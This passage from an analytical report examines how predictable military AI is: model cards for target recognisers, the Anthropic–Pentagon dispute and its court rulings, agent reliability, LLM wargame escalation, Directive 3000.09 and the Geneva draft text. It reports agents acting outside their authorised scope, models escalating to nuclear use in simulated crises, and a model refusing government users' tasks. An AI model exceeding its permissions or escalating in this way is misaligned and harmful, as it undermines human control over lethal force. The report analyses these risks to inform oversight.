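The force plans to use it in a dry farming district where contractors drill wells with lorry-mounted rigs. On the road, a rig's long steel mast lies flat over the cab and looks much like a set of launch tubes. The card has no row for drilling rigs. The supplier may never have thought of them, but an intelligence officer who compares the card with the district's traffic can spot the omission.

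Suppose the district has about 20 launchers, 500 cargo lorries and 200 drilling rigs. From the card, the commander can expect alerts on about 19 launchers and 10 cargo lorries. There could be anywhere from 0 to 200 alerts on rigs, so between 8 and 65 per cent of all alerts could be right.

If the weapon attacks without anyone checking its alerts, the commander should keep it away from places where rigs work. If an operator approves each attack, the commander can warn operators about rigs and tell them to hold fire unless they can see launch tubes. Meanwhile, a crew could fly the drone over 60 different rigs in friendly territory. If it raised no false alarms, the rule of thumb for zero failures would put the false-alarm rate for rigs below about 5 per cent, or 10 of the 200 rigs in the district. At least about half of the alerts would then be right. If it raised many false alarms, the force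 could ask the supplier to retrain the model on pictures of rigs.

A commander who saw only the overall figures, 93 per cent detection and under 2 per cent false alarms, would have had no reason to ask about rigs. Bang did not say whether the summary card would have listed results for each type of vehicle.

### Why records are missing

Suppliers have good reasons to keep some information secret. A rival could save much of the cost of development by learning which images a company had bought, how it labelled them and which training settings worked. Secrecy can also protect soldiers, because an enemy who obtained the card in the example might disguise launchers as drilling rigs.

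These arguments are strongest for the images and settings. The commander needed only a table of the vehicle types, the number of each in the test and the errors. A rival would learn little from it, and the force could restrict access to keep it from the enemy. A summary card with this table might have given users more of what they needed than the full bill of materials, while revealing less of the supplier's method.

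Sometimes the supplier does not have the information either. Images bought from a data broker may arrive without a record of the camera, the place or the people who labelled them, and the licence may forbid passing on the details. A company that collected pictures from websites may not know where they originally came from, or may fear copyright claims if it lists them. Developers also often take a network that another organisation trained on millions of pictures and retrain it on a much smaller military collection, so they can fully document only the retraining. Trail of Bits wants the original providers to be more open, but a small drone company has little power to make them disclose more.

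Bang expected the Army to retrain some commercial models on military data that the companies could not see. The supplier's datasheet would then be out of date, and the Army would have to write the missing parts. Operators without the right security clearance might not be allowed to read those parts, though the Army could usually give them an unclassified list of vehicles and conditions.

A buyer can insist only on what it has paid for, so a programme office that buys the right to use a model but not its datasheet may later have to negotiate for it with the only company that has one. The Army has some bargaining power. Bang conceded that industry is better at developing algorithms, but Colonel Chris Anderson, an Army manager for data and AI, argues in the US Army's *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* that the service's data are part of its "unique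 value proposition" to companies. The Army could give a supplier access to its labelled images on condition that the supplier documents the resulting model.

### The auditors' finding and the September 2026 rule

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted more than 685 AI projects across the Pentagon, including at least 232 run by the Army. Courtney, a US Navy officer, quotes the GAO's 2023 finding that the Pentagon had no department-wide guidance on acquiring AI. He argues that gaps in buying practice remain, and in April 2026 he was still recommending a standard AI bill of materials.

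He also wants binding formats for data cards, because the armed services label their data differently. Each service also sets its own standard of evidence, so the Navy has no formal obligation to accept a test report that satisfied the Air Force. In the defence act signed in December 2025, Congress required the Pentagon to set up a team by June 2026 to develop a common framework for assessing models, including standards for performance and testing.

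Linchpin itself continued, and European Security & Defence's *The Pentagon's New Project Linchpin* (2025) lists software bills of materials and tracking data origins among the project's objectives.

A broader Department of War instruction, *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), took effect on 8 September 2026. It requires software teams across the department to keep a record of the "models, versions, and significant datasets used to generate or test software" and to include it in the evidence they assemble about the software. The instruction covers software at any price but exempts research and prototypes until they move into acquisition or operational use, and the department's components can request exceptions.

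The rule may be narrower than it first appears, because it is in a section mostly about programmers who use AI to write code. Read literally, it covers a language model that wrote part of a drone's steering software, but not necessarily the images used to train the drone's recogniser. However, the rule's stated purpose, in the same paragraph, is to trace "AI-driven components", which supports a wider reading.

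Another paragraph, which more clearly covers recognisers, requires the department's components to set measurable performance benchmarks for every "AI-enabled capability", check before deployment that the system meets them, and keep monitoring it in use. The rocket-launcher recogniser could pass such a check without being tested on a drilling rig if the people who set the benchmarks did not know where the force would use it.

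The instruction also makes obtaining broad rights to source code, documentation and algorithms the default. Its list does not mention training data, so a programme office that wants a datasheet would be wise to require one in the contract.

### Suppliers that change or disable a model

President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. It orders a revision of Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons and requires agencies to use contracts or other means to limit suppliers' control over AI systems that troops depend on. Companies must not be able to block, disable or degrade such a system, or to "materially modify" it without the government's knowledge and approval.

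The clause could protect crews from secret updates. If the change counted as material, a supplier would need approval for an update like the earlier one that raised a recogniser's score but introduced new errors. The White House's summary of the memorandum, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), omits the word "materially", and that omission would make the rule stricter. Under the memorandum's own wording, a supplier could treat routine retraining as too minor to need approval.

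As far as the law allows, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant waivers of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), expects these policies to become contract requirements. The policies do not require suppliers to disclose training data. The Pentagon's dispute with the language-model company Anthropic involves a separate question: whether a supplier may restrict how the military uses its model.

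The buyer wants the clause because a crew could die if a company switched off its software during a battle. But if a supplier discovered that its recogniser mistakes ambulances for military lorries, under the clause it could not withdraw the model by itself and would have to persuade the government to act. The September instruction requires suppliers to report critical vulnerabilities within a set time, but it was written mainly to address cyberattacks. Contracts should therefore require equally prompt reports of dangerous recognition errors.

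### From the buyer to the unit

Under the instruction, the evidence about a piece of software goes to the officials who assess its risks and authorise its use, but nobody is required to give crews a version they can use. An authorising official could read the card for the rocket-launcher recogniser and approve the software for general use without knowing about the wells, and the intelligence officer who knows about them might never see the card. NSPM-11 also allows the government to know about and approve a change without telling the people who operate the weapon.

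Faster approval could widen this gap. *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models* (Mitchell, 2026) describes an automated Army service, opened on 23 October, that checks suppliers' code for security. The Army's acting chief information officer wants companies to get a "green check mark" within minutes. This check can find flaws that let intruders into the software, but a recogniser with secure code can still mistake a drilling rig for a launcher.

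The Army is also building a "model armory", from which soldiers will be able to request the AI tools they need, according to the US Army's *Harnessing AI for the future*. The armory would be a natural place to attach a one-page card to each model, listing the vehicles and conditions covered in testing and the changes since the last version.

The card would have to match the software on the unit's drones. Bradley Boyd, a visiting fellow at the Hoover Institution, told European Security & Defence that military networks cannot carry updates to models in the field quickly enough, so some systems will lag behind. A crew could then download the card for version 3 while its drones still run version 2. The drone's control screen should show the version number, and the crew should check it against the card before launch.

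## Language-model agents and the Anthropic dispute with the Pentagon

A model card can list the vehicles and weather in which testers tried a recogniser. A language model produces text in response to text, and people can ask it for almost anything, so nobody can write such a list for it. An agent is a language model that plans a task and carries it out in several steps using software tools. In 2026 the US Department of War and Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, disagreed over who decides whether such a system may choose and attack targets without human involvement.

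### Anthropic's two exceptions

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in one of Anthropic's two lawsuits, sets out the undisputed facts. The Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, in March 2025, and that July it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract, since Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see how the Pentagon used the model.

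In autumn 2025 the Department asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every AI contract include a similar term, in the same memo that set the 30-day target for deploying new models.

*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) gave Anthropic's reasons on 26 February. Amodei, the company's chief executive, defined fully autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets with no human involved. He thought they might prove critical to national defence, but wrote that frontier AI systems "are simply not reliable enough" to power them today. He added that, without proper oversight, such weapons could not be relied on to exercise the judgement that trained troops do. He also said that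 Anthropic had offered to work with the Department on research to make the models more reliable, and that the Department had not accepted.

The statement contains no error rates or test results, so a reader cannot check the claim or tell what level of reliability would satisfy Anthropic. In a January email to the Department, Amodei had said the proposed limits came from the company's knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". A developer usually knows more about these than a buyer does. But Anthropic also said that dropping the limits would contradict its values, and a buyer may reasonably find it hard to separate a supplier's technical warning from its moral objections.

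Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to the undisputed account in the court's order, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He said that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the Department. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Department, later said that Anthropic's leaders had proposed in December that officials call the company in real time to request an exception. A crew with a minute to act would hardly have time to call. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other part in operational decisions.

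The Department has a good argument that the armed forces should decide how to use their weapons, because they know the mission and are responsible for the attack. But a commander cannot learn what the model will do from a contract that permits every lawful use. Even if the Department was right about who should decide, it needed evidence about the model's reliability, and Anthropic was one of the few organisations that could help supply it.

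Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept. When it refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, but gave departments such as the Department of War six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and signed the formal determination on 3 March. In June, NDTV carried a Bloomberg report that the military had used Anthropic's tools in its operations in Iran.

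### Two courts on an unpredictable model

In his memo of 2 March justifying the designation, Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation, and that the model might "drift" and degrade as the company introduced new data. He wrote that the Department would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party".

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She also found that the designation broke the law Hegseth had relied on, which concerns sabotage by an "adversary". Anthropic had submitted unrebutted evidence that a deployed Claude model is static and that the company cannot alter it or shut it down. To change the model, Anthropic must train a new one, which the Department and its cloud providers test before use. The government conceded that Claude was no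 riskier than any other "black box" model.

A deployed model therefore cannot drift in Michael's sense. Claude could still surprise its users through distribution shift or new errors in a replacement model.

The government won the other lawsuit, which concerned a different statute. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) upheld the exclusion by two votes to one on 25 September. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that this statute covers manipulation by "any person", so the supplier need not be hostile. The majority noted that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from performing tasks for government users. On this reasoning, the training could constrain military operations even if Anthropic never touched the model after delivery.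 According to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the statute did not authorise the exclusion.

A refusal in the middle of an operation would be an automation surprise. Lin's order describes one case of Claude refusing prompts, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian agency that was using the commercial model instead of Claude Gov. The Department can test the frozen model for refusals before deployment by giving it thousands of realistic requests, but it cannot try every request a user might make. It would have to test a rival's model in the same way, because other leading developers also train their models to refuse some requests.

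Government lawyers and judges stressed how hard AI models are to understand and predict. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that Justice Department lawyers called AI models "staggeringly enormous and opaque" at a July hearing. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that, in the Washington case, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that "the model is still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Anthropic had used much the same premise to argue for keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons. If a model is too opaque for the Department to rule out hidden faults, the Department will also struggle to show that the model can choose targets safely, whoever supplies it. Neither ruling settled whether any current model is reliable enough to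 choose targets.

The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the Washington case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later the court had not decided, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to the rehearing because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the Department can remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the Department. myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* reports that the ruling does not stop other agencies from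 using Claude.

### Why an agent is harder to foresee than a recogniser

Unlike a frozen recogniser, a language model often gives different answers to the same question. It takes the text so far and calculates a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Software then picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

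Suppose an officer asks a model what to do about a parked lorry. At the decisive point in its answer, the model gives "observe" a probability of 60 per cent and "strike" 40 per cent. Two identical runs will choose different words 48 per cent of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). Every later word depends on that choice, so one run may produce a page of reasons to watch the lorry and the other a page of reasons to destroy it. An officer who reads only one page cannot tell how close the two probabilities were.

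Engineers can reduce this variation by lowering a setting called temperature, *T*. The software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so they add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, probabilities of 60 and 40 per cent become about 69 and 31 per cent. At zero, the software always picks the most probable token, here "observe".

Even at zero temperature, identical requests can produce different text. He and Thinking Machines Lab (2025), in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, sent one model the same question 1,000 times at that setting and received 80 different answers. Servers process requests in batches whose size depends on how busy they are. Batch size changes the order in which the computer adds numbers, which changes the rounding. A tiny rounding difference can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. When the researchers rewrote the calculations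 so that batch size did not affect them, all 1,000 answers were the same. A military that runs a model on its own computers could make the same change, though the model would run somewhat more slowly.

Repeatable answers make an agent easier to investigate, but a commander still cannot foresee how it will respond to a message nobody has tried. Rewording a request without changing its meaning can change the answer. The order of information may matter too, and ten intelligence reports can arrive in 3,628,800 different orders. Testers could divide a recogniser's inputs by camera angle, weather and terrain and try each combination, but they have no comparable way to divide up everything an officer might type or an agent might read in a captured document.

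A language-model agent's outputs are also harder to score. The radar recognisers described earlier chose one of 40 vehicle types, so a computer could count their mistakes. An agent may write a plan, search a database or send a message to another agent. Good plans can look different from each other, and one wrong map reference may be enough to make a plan bad. Human experts can judge such work, but they are slow and may disagree.

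An agent is also more likely to fail at a task with more steps. If each step independently succeeds 99 per cent of the time, and one failure ruins the task, the chance of completing 50 steps is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 per cent.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% |

Real steps are seldom independent. An agent may notice and correct a mistake, and one that repaired half its errors would finish the 50 steps about 78 per cent of the time. But a false fact accepted at the third step can make every later step wrong, and the finished report may still read as smoothly as a correct one. A commander therefore needs to know how often an agent completes whole tasks of the kind planned, because a score for single steps may be a poor predictor of this.

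Some failures have more to do with agents exceeding their permissions than with a lack of skill. In 2026, developers and outside evaluators found that leading agents sometimes acted outside their authorised scope. OpenAI shelved its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra partly for that reason, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

Ordinary code can limit some of the consequences, as run-time assurance does for an aircraft. An agent with no connection to a weapon cannot launch it by itself. Code can also restrict which databases the agent reads and how long it runs. But code cannot check whether the agent's summary of the evidence is true, and a person may launch a weapon because of a false summary.

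### Crises played by language models

Researchers have studied how language models behave in military crises mainly by having them play wargames. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight copies of one model each govern a fictional nation for 14 turns. On each turn, a copy could choose from 27 kinds of action, ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. They tested five models in three scenarios, which began with no crisis, an invasion or a cyberattack, and ran each combination ten times. They scored every action for severity and tracked the totals.

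All five models escalated at times, in patterns that were hard to predict, and a few runs ended in nuclear attacks. GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, more than doubled its escalation score over the game even in the scenario that began without a crisis. The least predictable model was a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm. Ten runs can reveal a tendency to escalate but are too few to rule out a rare disaster. If a model launches no nuclear weapon in ten independent runs, the true launch rate in that scenario could be as high as 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

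A fixed menu of actions makes results easy to count but hides differences in reasoning and detail. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) let five models give free-form answers. They asked each model the same questions repeatedly and used software to score how similar pairs of answers were in meaning. They had first checked that rewording a text without changing its meaning changed the score little.

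All five models gave answers that differed in substance, and some pairs of recommendations had almost nothing in common. The researchers then set the temperature to zero and reworded the questions. For most models, rewording could change the answers more than random sampling had. A staff officer who always gets the same reply to one question may therefore overestimate the model's consistency, because a colleague who phrases the question differently may get different advice.

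These experiments used models that developers have since replaced. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Across 21 games with 329 turns in total, each model played the leader of a nuclear power against another model or a copy of itself. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The available actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

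At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, but all-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model surrendered or made a lasting concession, although models sometimes reduced the level of violence. Threats more often led the opponent to escalate than to give way.

The effect of deadlines matters most for predictability. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games with no fixed end and won none. In games with a known final turn, it escalated sharply and won three-quarters of the time. A tester who had tried only the open-ended games would have described the model as cautious, and a commander using it under a deadline would have found it more aggressive than described.

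A simulated crisis can show that a model is capable of recommending a nuclear attack, and that a small change in the question can alter its advice. Testers can use such results to decide what to examine in a real system. But the 95 per cent figure does not estimate how often a fielded system would recommend nuclear use. The researcher chose the scenario, the escalation ladder and the rules, and the models may have responded as they would to a game, in which escalation kills nobody. A model that helps an analyst sort drone reports also has a different task and different instructions, and a person reads its output.

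People also escalate in wargames, so human results would help to interpret the models' behaviour. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared the responses of 214 national security experts to a fictional crisis between the United States and China with those of language models simulating teams of players. The two groups broadly agreed but differed on particular actions, and the models could be more aggressive. A force would learn more by running its own system, with its actual instructions and data, alongside the staff who will use it. It should run each scenario many times with different wording and deadlines, and repeat the tests whenever the supplier replaces the model.

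### The Pentagon's network of agents

In June 2026 the Pentagon announced that it would field AI tools for battle management, decision support and targeting. Cameron Stanley, its chief digital and AI officer, said the department was building "an interoperable network of AI agents". NDTV reported that he expected the network to give commanders better information sooner and promised that human judgement would remain central whenever the military chose a target.

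Stanley did not say in the statement which jobs the agents will do, which models they use or how often they make mistakes. The same day, Bloomberg reported that a targeting doctrine revised in April describes future systems in which AI starts actions while people monitor them. A Pentagon official replied that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

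If a person decides whether to launch a weapon, that decision still depends on what the agents have found, left out and put first. Suppose that one agent collects reports about a building, a second matches them to a location, a third checks a list of protected sites and a fourth writes a recommendation. If each does its part correctly 98 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all four are right about 92 per cent of the time. Of 100 recommendations in a day, about eight would contain an error, and one officer reviewing all 100 in an eight-hour shift would have less than five minutes for each.

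The officer can catch an error only if the screen shows some sign of it. A wrong map reference may stand out beside a photograph, but if the first agent missed a report that the building is now a school, the recommendation will still look complete. Agreement among several agents, like that between the two Patriot batteries, doesn't help much if they all use the same language model or read the same faulty report.

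Agents might also prevent human mistakes. Targeting experts mentioned in the Bloomberg report hope that software could compare planned targets with public sources such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a person to review. Finding such errors had recently become urgent because the Pentagon was investigating a strike on an Iranian school beside a naval base that killed an estimated 120 children. An agent could check every target on a long list without fatigue, and a false alarm would take only a few minutes of an officer's time.

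The Pentagon could test the claim that a human decides each strike. In exercises, instructors could mix recommendations containing known errors with sound ones and count how many of each the officers approve. They could show some officers only the agents' summary and others the original reports too. If officers approved nearly all the faulty recommendations, human judgement would be central to the process in name only.

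After a real strike, investigators would also need a full record of what each agent read, wrote and sent to the others, and which model version it used. If investigators rerun the agents without controlling the sampling and the calculations, the agents may give the right answer the second time.

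## What US policy and the Geneva draft text require

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version, requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each attack, though Pentagon officials have promised that human judgement will remain central when the military chooses targets. States have been discussing international rules for these weapons in Geneva for more than ten years. The directive and the draft text from those talks both contain clauses on whether people can foresee what a weapon will do.

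### Directive 3000.09

The 2023 directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The weapon still counts as autonomous if an operator watches it and can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A specific group can be a particular formation of tanks, but not every tank of a certain model. An FPV drone whose pilot locks it on to one truck is therefore semi-autonomous, while a drone sent to attack any tank it finds in a valley is autonomous.

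The directive covers both kinds but excludes systems that are not weapons. A language-model agent that recommends targets from a headquarters computer probably falls outside it, even if officers approve nearly all of its recommendations.

Testing and training must give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will function as anticipated in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. The weapon must also complete its attacks within limits of time, area and other conditions that match the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must break off or get further operator input. Ordinary code can enforce limits of time and area, as it enforced the altitude floor on the X-62A. It is much harder to show that a target recogniser will work against an enemy who is devising new disguises.

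Designers must also minimise the probability and consequences of failures. The directive's glossary defines this as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not as avoiding all risk by never attacking. The definition is sensible because no weapon is free of error, but the directive does not specify an acceptable level.

Controls must be "readily understandable to trained operators". They should make clear which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform, and give feedback on the system's status. A Patriot control panel that met this standard in 2003 would have warned the tactical director that readying the launchers could fire them, but it would not have shown the crew why the software had classified an aircraft as a missile. A separate clause calls for technologies and data sources that "relevant personnel" can audit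 and explain, but does not define that term, so a programme office could claim to comply because its engineers can explain the system, even if no operator can.

The armed services must certify that operators have trained on the system's capabilities. Training must also help operators and commanders understand the limits of the system's autonomy in realistic conditions, including those an enemy might create. This rule would have required the Army to teach Patriot crews about the misclassifications its tests had found. But the directive sets no pass mark and does not tie an operator's certificate to a software version.

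### Retesting and senior review

The directive's rules on retesting suit hand-written software better than learned models. They refer to a system's "operating states" and to a matrix of the possible transitions between them. A launcher might have the states "standby", "ready" and "firing". If an update lets it go from "ready" to "firing" without an order, the matrix changes, and the weapon may need an entirely new operational test.

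Retraining a recogniser can change which vehicles cause a drone to go from "searching" to "attacking" without altering any state or transition. A tester who looked only for new states would miss the four new errors in the earlier example of a drone update. A broader clause requires appropriate tests after any change to ensure that "critical safety features" have not degraded. The directive does not specify whether recognising a bus as a bus is such a feature. It should count as one, because correct recognition may be all that prevents an attack on the passengers.

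Testers must also confirm that developers can quickly reprogram a weapon's AI with new data. This helps a force correct a dangerous error, but the directive does not require anyone to compare the old and new versions image by image. The directive also requires the service that owns the weapon to watch for changes in the surroundings, which could include new enemy camouflage, that call for more tests.

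Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times, joined by the under secretary for research for the first review and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. They check the plans or results of testing, the controls, the training and the legal review. A modified weapon needs new approvals if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those the officials approved.

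Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review. So are supervised autonomous weapons that defend staffed bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or mass attacks, provided that they target objects, not people. Patriot, which has killed friendly airmen, would probably be exempt in its automatic mode, but the rules on testing, controls and training would still apply to it. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need.

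### Revisions ordered in 2026

President Trump's June memorandum, NSPM-11, gave the department 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update the directive and ordered annual reviews of it. The memorandum, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), defines reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions. It defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance in varied circumstances, including "outside intended operating conditions". It does not define predictability or explainability.

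A recogniser that still worked well in snow after training only in deserts would be robust by this definition, even if nobody had expected it to work there. But a commander deciding whether to launch in snow needs to know beforehand whether it will work. The memorandum also gave officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security. Those methods could supply the figures missing from the directive.

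Two other proposals affect how the directive would work in practice. Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April, describes future systems in which AI starts actions while people monitor them. If those actions include attacks on targets the AI has selected, the 2023 directive would treat such a system as a supervised autonomous weapon, and most offensive uses would need senior review. The Senate proposal would give an autonomous warfare command authority over its own operational tests, which could reduce the role of the Pentagon's director of operational testing, who oversees test standards under the directive.

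### The Geneva draft

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines, booby traps and incendiary bombs. The convention's group of governmental experts works by consensus, so a single state can block a text. Its working draft of 18 December 2025, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention in those tasks. Because of concerns that the word "identify" would narrow the definition, the chair added that a weapon still counts if a person set its target parameters beforehand (Reaching Critical Will, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*).

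The December draft prohibits the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires. It also says that states should ensure the people responsible can adequately anticipate and control those effects. States can do this by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks the weapon may make by itself. The draft also says that the weapon should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, including by learning during use.

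States should also test these weapons, including in realistic simulations, and train operators and their superiors, so that people understand what the weapons can and cannot do. States should review any modification with a "significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects.

An earlier version of the Geneva draft went further, asking states to make the weapons' effects "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for their use". In January 2026, Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) objected to the deletion of this clause, which was unusually useful because it specified who had to be able to predict and understand the effects.

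The four terms were back in the draft by July. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) reports that the July draft required the weapons' identification, selection and engagement functions to be "adequately predictable and reliable" and called for tests in "realistic and variable" environments.

In August, the chair suggested removing "adequately", which he considered ambiguous, and applying predictability to a weapon's effects as well as its operation. He explained the changes at the group's last session, from 31 August to 4 September. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), which records his remarks, is an unofficial machine-made transcript, so the exact wording is uncertain.

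The clause is much more demanding because it covers effects as well as operation. A landmine could satisfy a clause about operation alone, but not one about effects. Likewise, a drone's recogniser might behave on every street as it did in tests, but the commander still could not foresee whether a bus would drive into the search area.

### The argument over "predictable" and "explainable"

Pakistan made the fullest case for keeping the four terms. Its delegate argued that people can judge beforehand whether an attack will be lawful only if the weapon is predictable, meaning they can anticipate its behaviour, and reliable, meaning it consistently behaves that way. After an attack, investigators need traceability and explainability to establish what happened and who was responsible. Brazil and the ICRC made similar arguments, and Ireland, Austria, Belgium, Chile and Armenia also supported the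 terms.

Pakistan's argument is stronger for predictability than for explainability. Investigators can blame a commander for ignoring a known weakness, such as the recogniser's failure in snow, without knowing what causes it. They would need an explanation to decide whether testers should have found an error that nobody had seen before.

Several states objected to some or all of the terms:

- Russia said it did not understand what predictability, traceability and explainability meant or how states would apply them, but offered to help define them.
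- India could work with "predictable" and "reliable" but had reservations about "explainable" and "traceable". It said these did not come from the law of war, and that it did not know what they would mean for weapon design.
- The United States said the law of war contains no abstract requirement to understand a weapon. It proposed tests of reliability, so that people could understand a weapon's capabilities, limitations and expected effects well enough to follow the rules on attack.
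- China wanted to delete "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable", which would leave only "reliable". It argued that international rules should not interfere too deeply in domestic affairs.

The complaint about definitions is fair, since researchers also use these words in different ways, but that is a reason to define the words, as Russia offered to do, rather than delete them. China's version would keep only a property that landmines already have. The US version is better because it keeps the link to expected effects. The United States was also objecting to language that resembles its own policy, since Directive 3000.09 asks for explainable technologies and lists traceability among the Defense Department's AI principles. A government can consistently adopt a standard for itself and oppose it as an international rule, but it can hardly call the standard meaningless.

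Other states would accept the terms with a qualifier. Türkiye asked the chair to restore "adequately", arguing that absolute predictability is not a realistic standard for learning systems. Its delegate said the clause, read literally, could demand a guarantee that nobody can give for any complex system. France said that total explainability may be neither possible nor necessary, and wanted "adequately" or "sufficiently" before "predictable, explainable and traceable". Israel also asked for a qualifier, but wanted to delete the part of the clause about functioning and effects.

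Türkiye is right about the literal reading. Nobody can say which image a recogniser with scattered errors will get wrong next, so no such recogniser is predictable without qualification. But "adequately" means little unless the text specifies what the predictability has to be adequate for. One delegation supplied a purpose in another United Nations transcript, saying that a system should be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement and ensure that the weapon's effects comply with the law. By that test, the same recogniser could be adequately predictable for one mission but not for another.

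### Simulations and modifications

The delegates also disagreed about how closely tests should resemble combat. The chair had removed the word "realistic" before "simulations" because states could not agree on what it meant. He also wanted to prevent anyone from using a battlefield as a testing ground. Ireland wanted the word back and warned that purely virtual simulations would not be enough. The ICRC suggested simulations that represent the expected surroundings as closely as feasible. The ICRC's wording is preferable because a recogniser that does well in simulated snow may still fail in real snow. A state could meet that standard by using real vehicles on a test range, without experimenting in a war.

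By the summer, the draft asked states to review modifications with a "substantial impact" on a weapon's targeting functions or effects. New Zealand pointed out that a state may have to review a modification to find out whether its impact is substantial. It suggested deleting "substantial" or replacing it with "material". The United Arab Emirates wanted to keep "substantial" so that minor changes would not automatically lead to a review.

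The United States proposed a different test, which asks whether a change could make the weapon unlawful in all circumstances or substantially alter the circumstances in which a force may lawfully use it. A reviewer could apply this test to a retrained recogniser. If the new version began to mistake buses for tanks, it might no longer be lawful to use near roads, even if its overall score had risen. But the reviewer would know about this error only if someone had compared the two versions, so the test does not resolve New Zealand's difficulty.

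### The Red Cross proposal

The ICRC considers the July draft a sufficient basis for negotiations but wants a stricter, binding treaty that would prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) reports that the ICRC counts a weapon as unpredictable if its operator cannot foresee what will happen when the weapon applies force, whether the cause lies in the weapon's design or arises "during use". "During use" is important for learned models because a weapon that is predictable on a test range can become unpredictable when the weather or the enemy's camouflage changes.

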